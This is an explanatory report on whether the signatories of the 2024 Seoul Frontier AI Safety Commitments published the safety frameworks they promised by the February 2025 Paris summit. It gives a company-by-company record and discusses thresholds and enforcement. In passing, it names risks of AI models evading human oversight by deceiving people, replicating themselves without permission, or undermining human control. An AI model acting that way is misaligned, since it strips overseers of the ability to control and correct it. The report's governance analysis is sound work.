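# Did AI companies deliver the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul by February 2025?

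## What the companies promised in May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are eight voluntary undertakings on severe risks from advanced AI. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies had signed by then, and four more joined later. Every signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, by "the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the original sixteen had a little under nine months. A few already had frameworks, and the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), said companies would publish them "where they have not done so already".

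### The vocabulary

The signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose systems that can handle many kinds of work and are at least as capable as "the most advanced models". The definition includes no numerical threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) noted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that an earlier, otherwise identical version had "today's most advanced models", and that without "today's" the frontier moves as models improve. In mid-2024 they counted GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as frontier systems. A model can drop out of the category without changing if rivals release better ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier without a fixed cut-off for model size or training computation.

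Safety frameworks go by many names, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes them as corporate policies that outline how a company manages risk and justify why this approach keeps risk acceptable. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, and the first company policy followed in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

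A safety framework is usually a chain of if-then rules. A company works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, say by helping someone make a biological weapon. It names the ability a model would need for that, called a capability threshold. It then tests its models for the ability and specifies in advance which protections must be in place once a model has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, which METR reproduces, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

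Thresholds can take other forms. An outcome threshold names a harm that the model could make possible. Meta's framework, for example, includes the spread of known biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. A company can also state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally as a severity of harm and a probability. Older industries do this routinely. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

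Koessler and colleagues consider numerical limits of this kind more principled than capability thresholds, but doubt that anyone can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to base decisions on them. They recommend writing down a risk tolerance, using it to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk. Some mitigations protect the model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Others limit what users can get from a deployed model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, monitoring for misuse, or restricting access. Stelling and colleagues also include assurance processes, which provide positive evidence of safety where the other measures are not enough. The risk that remains after mitigation is called residual risk.

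### The eight undertakings

AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs that together can be used as a checklist.

| Item | What each company undertook to do |
|---|---|
| Preamble | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit |
| I. Risk assessment | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
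| II. Thresholds | Set intolerable-risk thresholds, and check whether a model has breached them and how close it has come |
| III. Mitigations | Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights |
| IV. Breaches | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; continue only if it assesses that residual risk would stay below; in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy the model |
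| V. Investment | Keep investing in its ability to do all of the above, and monitor whether its mitigations remain adequate |
| VI. Accountability | Adhere to I–V, and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for doing so |
| VII. Public transparency | Report publicly on implementation, unless that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society; share further detail with trusted actors |
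| VIII. Outsiders | Explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

Paragraph IV is the strongest item on the list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, treats restricting development and deployment until safeguards work as a key requirement of the commitments. But the company itself assesses the residual risk, against a threshold it set. Paragraph VIII is much weaker than it first looks. Because it includes the words "if at all", a company can satisfy it by disclosing that it involves no outsiders.

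The preamble also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they disclose the changes in public updates and give their reasons. Revising a framework without disclosing it is therefore a breach. Separately, the companies affirmed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), protection against insider threats and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images. None of these had a deadline.

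### The promise on thresholds

Paragraphs III and IV depend on paragraph II, because a company without a threshold has no level to keep risk below and no point at which it has to stop.

Under paragraph II each company will set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and will assess whether its models have breached them. Those duties are firm. The qualities that would make a threshold worth having come in the softer form of "should":

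- The company should define its thresholds with input from trusted actors, including, as appropriate, its home government, which means the government of the country where it has its headquarters.
- The thresholds should fit the international agreements that this government has joined.
- The company should explain how it decided on them.
- It should give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

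According to a footnote to the paragraph, companies may define thresholds using model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. Whichever they use, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

Under that condition, a company that promises never to release a model with unacceptable risks has not set a threshold, since no test result could show that it had crossed one. Anthropic's weapons threshold comes closer to meeting the condition, because researchers can give novices access to a model and measure how much it helps them, though someone still has to decide what counts as significant help. The signatories did not specify who should be able to make the assessment, so a threshold that only the company's own staff can check arguably meets the condition.

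The demands for an explanation and for outside input address a different weakness, which is that a company has an interest in where its own limit falls. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. Governments took on part of that work in Seoul. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union announced in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024) that they planned to identify thresholds for severe risk with companies, researchers and civil society, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. Their examples of severe risks included a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors towards chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by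 deceiving people or replicating itself without permission.

The companies' own text gives no such examples and doesn't define "severe" or "intolerable". In February 2025, the month of the deadline, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) still found no common definition or scale of intolerable risk. Its own proposal included large-scale discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, while company frameworks at the time dealt mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models. Two companies could therefore both satisfy paragraph II with thresholds for different dangers, set at very different levels of risk.

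Paragraphs II and IV also fit together awkwardly when a company sets its threshold at a capability. A filter that blocks dangerous requests does not remove the capability, so the model stays over the threshold however good the filter is. To keep risk "below the thresholds" under paragraph IV, the company must also decide how much residual risk it will accept with the filter in place. The signatories were free to state such a risk tolerance but did not undertake to.

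### The signatories

| Headquarters | Original signatories, May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |

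The UK government added the four late names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the four companies the same day and noted that NVIDIA is mainly a hardware company. The Paris summit opened three days later.

### What the promise left open

The two governments and the companies appointed nobody to check whether the companies delivered, and set no penalty for failing to. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions a civil society tracker that took on the checking. When a reporter asked the British technology ministry in May 2024 whether it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, the computer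 scientist who leads the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the deal in the government's press release but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

In January 2025 the UK government repeated that it intended to introduce binding requirements for the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models (UK Parliament, 2025). That July a parliamentary question asked what ministers were doing to make the signatories keep their commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected them to do so and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The matter was still open in September 2026, when Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether the government thought voluntary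 commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The signatories also did not agree on the minimum content of a framework. The available guidance was not binding. The Frontier Model Forum proposed five components but acknowledged that other approaches might also meet the commitments. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), published five days before the deadline, grouped current practice under risk assessment, mitigation and governance as a starting point for discussion. An early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, had already warned that a company could publish a basically meaningless framework and people might not notice. The post also described the lack of any provision on internal deployment, where a company uses a model for its own AI research, as a shortcoming.

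The commitments cover only frontier AI models, and some signatories may never have had a model that met the definition. This later allowed the argument that those companies owed nothing under the commitments.

Whether a company delivered depends on three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether it published a framework by 10 February 2025, which can be checked by finding the document and its date. The second is whether the document contains what was promised, above all intolerable-risk thresholds and a commitment to stop, which takes a close reading against the eight paragraphs. The third is whether the company then followed its framework, which is the hardest to establish because the evidence is mostly inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that adherence often remains unclear to outsiders. Stelling and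 colleagues attribute part of the problem to the frameworks' vague wording, which can make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

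## Who published a framework, and when, up to 10 February 2025

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework. Five did so before 2025 and seven in the first three months of that year, several in the week before the Paris summit. Nine had published, or very probably had, by the time the summit opened. Whether Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI had published by then is unconfirmed, and xAI's document was only a draft.

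### Frameworks from 2023 and 2024

Anthropic was the first signatory to publish a framework. It released its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and put a second version into effect on 15 October 2024, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). That version was still in force when the Paris summit opened, since METR lists the next one, 2.1, under March 2025. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and requires stricter protection at each level. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reviews the company's first year under the policy. The company found a few lapses, such as finishing a set of evaluations three days late, and judged that they posed minimal risk. No other signatory had operated a framework for a full year by then.

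OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which it scores each model from low to critical in several categories of risk, before and after mitigation. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described the beta as current and announced a revision for later that year. This progress report also covered some of the good practices affirmed in Seoul. OpenAI had no new framework to present in Paris, but it met the deadline because the existing one counted.

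Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) called the framework exploratory and set a target of full implementation by early 2025. The framework relies on "early warning evaluations", tests that the company runs often enough to notice when a model is approaching a dangerous capability.

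Three of the sixteen original signatories had therefore already published frameworks when they signed, as METR pointed out in August 2024. So the Seoul commitments could have prompted at most thirteen first frameworks from the original group.

A fourth framework came from outside the group, from Magic, an American company that builds AI models for programming. Magic had published its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness Policy by August 2024, when METR mentioned it in a footnote. The company promised not to deploy frontier coding models until it had tested them for dangerous capabilities and put mitigations in place, but it had not yet developed the detailed tests.

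The fifth is the AI Safety Framework from the South Korean internet company Naver, which covers misuse and loss of control over AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates the framework to 2024, but the month is unconfirmed. Since METR counted only three of the sixteen companies as having detailed policies before Seoul, Naver was apparently the first of the other thirteen to publish a framework.

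By the end of 2024, seven of the nearly nine months allowed had passed, and four of the sixteen original signatories had a framework.

### Guidance for the other companies

Companies starting from nothing had models to copy. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it hoped others would draw on its policy for their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published that August and updated in November, compared the three existing frameworks and extracted what they shared. METR later listed nine components:

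- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- mitigations for deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- testing that does not underestimate what a model can do
- a timetable for evaluations
- internal and external accountability
- a procedure for updating the policy

METR's list described three companies' practices rather than setting a standard, but a company could easily use it as a table of contents for its own framework. METR also wrote example frameworks, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier, and offered to help companies with their own. Amazon thanks METR in its framework for feedback during the drafting.

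The industry's own contribution was a Frontier Model Forum brief on the components of a framework. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Meta and Amazon joined later. Three of the six already had a framework and the other three had to write one. All six are among the twelve companies that published. Amazon's framework cites the Forum's work on evaluations, and Microsoft's refers to the Forum's security practices.

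Some of the guidance came out too late to be much help to companies that had to publish by 10 February 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Safety Frameworks Workstream* lists a brief on thresholds, the hardest part of the promise, under 7 February. The survey of emerging practices by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson came out on 5 February.

Companies also had a reason besides the Seoul commitments to write a framework that winter. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) points to the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that signed the code would have to adopt and implement a "Safety and Security Framework" and make it available to the EU's AI Office. A developer with European customers could therefore expect to need such a document whatever happened at the Paris summit. This makes it hard to say how many of the 2025 frameworks exist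 because of the Seoul commitments alone, although several companies named the commitments as their reason.

### The week before Paris

Meta published its framework on Monday 3 February, according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025). Meta's announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), presents the framework as in line with the company's Seoul commitment. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and governs decisions about releasing models. Those decisions matter more at Meta than at most of the other companies because its policy is to release models openly. Much of the announcement argues for open-source AI.

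A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, predicted that several more frameworks would be published within the week, "as AI companies try to look like they're meeting" the Seoul commitments. It was right about the timing.

On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its 2024 framework. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the new version came a week before the summit, and Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called the Seoul commitments an important step towards a collective effort. The revision made three main changes. It recommended a level of security for each dangerous capability. It required a safety case, which is an argument, open to assessment by others, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company body must approve the safety case before general release of a model that has reached a dangerous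 capability open to misuse. The revision also covered, for the first time, models that might deliberately undermine human control. Google had already met the deadline with the 2024 version, so the revision affects only which text was in force at the deadline.

G42 (2025), an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced its framework on Thursday 6 February in a press release that mentioned it had signed the Seoul commitments. OpenAI published its progress report on Friday, the same day four new names appeared on the UK government's list. The four included Magic, which had published its policy months earlier, and NVIDIA, whose framework is harder to date.

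### Five documents without a confirmed day

Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had all published their frameworks by March 2025, when METR linked to them in a new edition of its report, but those links do not establish the exact publication dates.

METR keeps an online index of published frameworks, which it dates 8 February 2025 in its list of posts. The short description in that list names eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. If METR wrote the description on that day, all three had published their frameworks at least two days before the summit. But METR adds to the index over time and may have rewritten the description later. The description leaves out Cohere and NVIDIA, but this is little evidence that they had not published, because it also leaves out Magic and Naver, whose frameworks came out in 2024.

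Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is labelled "Version 1 (February 2025)" on its cover and traces its origin to the Seoul commitments. Under the framework, Microsoft first screens its most advanced models for general abilities such as scientific reasoning and planning, then tests for dangerous capabilities in any model that stands out. Microsoft very likely published it before the summit, given the date on the cover, the explicit link to Seoul and its inclusion in METR's index.

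Amazon very probably met the deadline, although the text of its Frontier Model Safety Framework is undated. The file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which appears to give the dates 7 and 9 February. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon, wrote in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the company published it "as part of the Paris AI summit". That could mean just before the summit or during it, but publication on the opening day would still satisfy a promise to publish "by" the summit.

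The evidence conflicts on when xAI published its framework. METR's index entry of 8 February lists xAI, but the file that METR linked to in March has 20 February in its name. That file may be a revised draft that replaced an earlier one, in which case xAI published at least two days before the 10 February deadline. Or METR may have added xAI to the entry's description later, in which case xAI published ten days late.

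Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, dated its framework only "February 2025" in the file name, which doesn't show whether it was published by 10 February. Cohere described the document as the first published version, so no earlier version could have met the deadline.

NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment has no confirmed publication date, but the range can be narrowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with published or announced frameworks and put more than half of the announcements in 2025. If these are METR's twelve, at least seven of the frameworks date from 2025. The five older ones are those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver, so NVIDIA's is among the seven. It would therefore have been published between January and March 2025, either before or after the deadline.

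### The record, company by company

In this table, "on time" means the company had published a framework by 10 February 2025, whatever its quality. An asterisk marks each of the four later signatories.

| Signatory | Document | First published | In force on 10 February 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | On time |
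| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | The original beta | On time |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Second version, 4 February 2025 | On time |
| Magic* | AGI Readiness Policy | By August 2024 | The 2024 policy | On time |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024, month unconfirmed | The 2024 framework | On time |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Version 1.1 | On time |
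| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | First version | On time |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025, day unconfirmed | Version 1 | Very probably on time |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025, day unconfirmed | First version | Very probably on time |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025, day unconfirmed | First version, if already out | Unconfirmed |
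| xAI | Risk Management Framework (Draft) | February 2025, evidence conflicts | Draft, if already out | Unconfirmed, and a draft |
| NVIDIA* | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | January to March 2025 | First version, if already out | Unconfirmed |
| IBM | Summary of its AI governance practices | By March 2025 | Unconfirmed | Not counted by METR |
| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework for on-device AI | By March 2025 | Unconfirmed | Not counted by METR |
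| Inflection AI | None | – | – | Nothing published |
| Mistral AI | None | – | – | Nothing published |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | – | Nothing published |
| Zhipu.ai | None | – | – | Nothing published |
| MiniMax* | None | – | – | Nothing published |
| 01.AI* | None | – | – | Nothing published |

The last six rows are based on METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists these companies as having agreed to the commitments but not yet published a framework.

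### Reconciling the counts

Sources give different figures for how many companies delivered a framework, but most of these figures are compatible. They cover different companies, use different definitions of a framework and refer to different dates.

METR's count of companies with a published framework reached twelve of twenty in March 2025 and was still twelve in its December 2025 edition. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, also covered twelve developers that had published one. After the burst of early 2025, the total thus stayed the same for a year and a half.

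By the same count, eight companies did not deliver: the six that published nothing, plus IBM and Samsung. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses this figure and adds that all three Chinese signatories are among the eight.

Of the four late signatories, Magic and NVIDIA had published a framework, while MiniMax and 01.AI had not. Excluding all four raises the share that had published only slightly, from 60 per cent of all twenty signatories to 63 per cent, or ten of the original sixteen. There is a case for judging compliance with the deadline by the original sixteen, since the other four appeared on the official list so late.

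Including IBM and Samsung changes the count more. By METR's account, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without producing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework concerns on-device AI. METR leaves both out of its twelve. In a footnote to its March 2025 report, however, it called their documents "similar" and described them as responses to the Seoul commitments. Counting both gives fourteen of the twenty companies, or twelve of the original sixteen.

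METR's criterion is reasonable because the companies had promised a framework focused on severe risks, but some cases are borderline. METR counts Cohere's framework among the twelve, though it notes that the framework concentrates on risks to Cohere's business customers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. Depending on how strictly one reads the Seoul text, one could drop Cohere from the list or add Samsung.

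Whether to count xAI's draft is also a judgement call. Without it, the total in March 2025 falls to eleven of twenty, or nine of the original sixteen. Being a draft shouldn't by itself disqualify it, since OpenAI's framework was formally a beta and nobody disputes that it counts. But OpenAI stated rules that it applied to its models, while xAI outlined thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. Because xAI could hardly breach rules it had only said it could adopt, its draft can be read as a plan for a framework. The Seoul text doesn't exclude drafts, though, and METR counted this one from the start. The question affects only the early totals, because xAI later replaced the draft with a final version.

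On 10 February 2025 itself, the count depends on how much evidence one demands:

- Seven of the twenty signatories had certainly published: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Magic, Naver, Meta and G42. Six of them belong to the original sixteen.
- With Microsoft and Amazon, whose timing is very probable, the total is nine of twenty, or eight of sixteen.
- If Cohere and NVIDIA were also out in time, it is eleven of twenty, or nine of sixteen.
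- If xAI's draft was out too, and a draft counts, it reaches the full twelve of twenty, or ten of sixteen.

The best-supported estimate is therefore that nine of the twenty companies had published a framework by 10 February 2025, with twelve as the upper limit. Half of the original signatories had very probably published one.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports "75% compliance" with the commitments, which matches none of these counts. It bases the figure on twelve of the sixteen signatories having published frameworks by December 2024, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver had done so by then, which is four of sixteen, or 25 per cent. The figure of twelve dates from March 2025 at the earliest, and METR's twelve include Magic and NVIDIA, which were never among the sixteen. Adding IBM and Samsung to the ten original signatories on METR's list gives twelve of sixteen, but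 the December 2024 date would still be wrong because six of those ten published their first framework in 2025.

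## The signatories that published no framework

By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories have not published the safety frameworks they promised. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI published nothing, while IBM and Samsung published other kinds of documents.

### IBM and Samsung

IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) on time, on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit, but its content is the problem. The document is subtitled "IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework" and mentions the Seoul commitments in its first sentence. It describes IBM's practices as aligned with the commitments' "core objectives", which is a looser claim than having met the commitments.

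The practices are general. IBM refers to its ethics principles, a governance programme that tracks the origin of data and models, and a Responsible Use Guide for Granite, its family of language models. The guide, from October 2024, covers four steps, from preparing the training data to gathering feedback and making improvements. Much of the rest lists IBM's contributions to open-source projects and industry alliances.

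Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung tests its models on public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and a red team attacks them in an isolated environment. If the testers find a vulnerability, the developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or deploying a safer one, and the testers test again. This routine is sensible for product safety and is closer than anything else in either document to the process promised in paragraph IV, but Samsung names no level of risk at which it would have to stop.

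| Promised element | IBM | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on severe risks (preamble) | No; "a wide spectrum of risks" | No; mainly toxicity, bias, reliability and security |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds (II) | None | None |
| Mitigations that keep risk within thresholds (III) | General guardrails | Remedies for faults found in testing |
| Process for a breach (IV) | None | Remedy and retest, with no stopping point |
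| Commitment to halt in the extreme (IV) | None | None |
| Roles and responsibilities (VI) | A company-wide governance programme | A team that manages the framework |
| Role of outsiders (VIII) | Community scrutiny of its open models | None described |

On its *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, Samsung presents the framework as part of how it fulfilled the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" in February 2025. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* describes two agreements that companies made around the summit. Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments on risk thresholds. In the second agreement, fourteen companies, including six that had stayed out of the first, committed to work with governments and each other on AI safety. Samsung apparently means the second. A five-page account of product testing may well satisfy a pledge to collaborate, but that doesn't settle whether Samsung met the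 commitments on risk thresholds.

In mid-2026, IBM was still describing its framework in terms of principles, a governance programme and open-source tools.

### Mistral AI

Mistral, the leading French developer, is the most prominent European signatory that published no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave the company a failing grade, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and recommended that it publish a full safety framework.

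Mistral did not answer the institute's survey but did respond to its grade. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company objected that the method penalises open-source work. Mistral said that because it releases its model weights, businesses decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone would itself be a risk.

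Mistral was complaining about the grading, not explaining why it had no framework, but this is the closest thing to a reason the company is known to have given. It is a weak reason. The Seoul text has no exemption for open models, and Meta published a framework despite its policy of open release. A business that deploys a model responsibly can add controls, but someone who wants to misuse the model can leave them out, and the developer cannot take the weights back. A threshold would therefore matter most when the developer decides whether to release the model. Mistral's worry about closed doors is fair, but it also supports publishing a framework, which would let outsiders see how Mistral makes its own safety decisions.

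Mistral and IBM both signed the EU's code of practice, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the final code of July 2025, providers of models with systemic risk undertake to write a safety and security framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is close to what paragraph II of the Seoul commitments asks for. The European Commission has had powers to enforce European law on these models since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

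Mistral may therefore have written a framework that is available to regulators but not to the public, though this is unconfirmed. Such a document would not fulfil a promise to publish, but it would do more for safety than no document, and a regulator could enforce it, whereas nobody can enforce the Seoul commitments.

### Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute

Of the eight companies, Inflection, an American start-up, came closest to announcing a framework. In the UK government's press release of May 2024, its co-founder Reid Hoffman looked forward to discussing "our safety framework alongside other companies" at the French summit. None of the other seven mentioned a framework of its own in that release. Inflection had still not published the framework by December 2025.

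The Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation in Abu Dhabi, made no such announcement. Its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, expressed support for safe AI and said the institute was committed to making its language models open source. The institute and Inflection both remain on METR's list of signatories without a framework, and METR gives no reason for either. Neither organisation's status has been confirmed since December 2025.

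### The three Chinese signatories

Zhipu, which now operates as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said at the time that it was imperative to prioritise robust safety measures. MiniMax makes multimodal models and character-based chatbots, and 01.AI is an open-source developer founded by Kai-Fu Lee. According to MLex, both joined only three days before the February 2025 summit, so they could hardly have written a serious framework in time unless they had started before signing. But the promise still applied after the summit, and both have had well over a year since then to meet it.

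*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper for a June 2026 conference, reports that Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI have not published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute independently reached the same conclusion about Z.ai in its July 2026 index. Unlike Mistral, Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and the institute credits it with useful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from internal use of its models. But the institute says Z.ai relies on government guidance for the gravest risks, an approach it calls "complete passivity". The institute did not assess MiniMax or 01.AI, and no comparable account of either company exists.

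If Z.ai relies on its government, much depends on what Chinese companies have promised at home and what Chinese rules require of them.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to assess their models' safety before release, keep testing them afterwards and set up ways to manage vulnerabilities. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compares the pledge with the Seoul commitments and finds the language so similar, and sometimes identical, that he considers the pledge directly inspired by them. He writes that sixteen of the seventeen had not made such promises before, which implies that Zhipu was the exception. Whether MiniMax and 01.AI also signed is unconfirmed.

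Singer describes the Seoul commitments as fundamentally about setting red lines and deciding in advance what to do when a model crosses one. The Chinese pledge has more on data and infrastructure security and a specific provision on open-source projects, but it lacks that focus on red lines. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to show support for the industry. The companies updated the pledge in July 2025 and promised to strengthen their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". The update comes a little closer to addressing severe risks, but it still commits the companies only to assessment and sets no limit.

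However, Chinese companies may well feel more pressure to keep this pledge than one they made to the British and South Korean governments. The pledge came from an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry, and Singer notes that earlier initiatives from the same alliance foreshadowed binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Chinese regulation is also stricter than the Seoul commitments in some respects. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 adds detailed specifications for 31 categories of risk, but compliance is only recommended. American signatories faced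 no comparable federal requirement.

These rules partly substitute for paragraph I, since an outside authority checks the model before the public can use it, but they are a poor substitute for the rest. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* concludes that they mainly target harmful content and security problems and do little to prevent catastrophe. A model could pass every content test and still give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. China's AI Safety Governance Framework does name weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is non-binding. People outside China also can't learn from a company's filing with a regulator at what level of risk the company would stop.

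Such frameworks aren't foreign to China either, so that can't explain the missing ones. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for other developers to adopt, and any of the three signatories could have adapted it. It includes "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk in cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A company that crosses a red line may have to restrict further development or release.

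### Did companies behind the frontier owe a framework?

The best defence of the eight companies is that, under the text of the commitments, a company with no frontier models has nothing to demonstrate in a framework. AGORA's copy ends with a note that references to AI models "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only", and a frontier model has to match or exceed the most advanced models. The duties to assess risks, set thresholds and halt development all concern such models. The framework's stated purpose is also to demonstrate how a company has developed its frontier models responsibly.

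This is a reasonable reading of paragraphs I to IV, since nobody should expect Samsung to run a weapons evaluation on a small model in a home appliance. But the duty to publish is in the opening sentence, in which "the above organisations" undertake to publish a framework by the French summit, with no exception for companies whose models fall behind. The two governments understood it the same way, at least according to the UK government, which said on the day that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" unless they already had.

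The systems that Koessler and colleagues counted as frontier in mid-2024 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already had frameworks when they signed. If, as the defence holds, only the makers of such systems owed a framework, the promise to publish one required nothing new of anyone. It is then hard to see why thirteen other companies signed it or why two governments announced it as a breakthrough.

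A company behind the frontier could also have written a short, honest framework. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for such companies and works in two stages.

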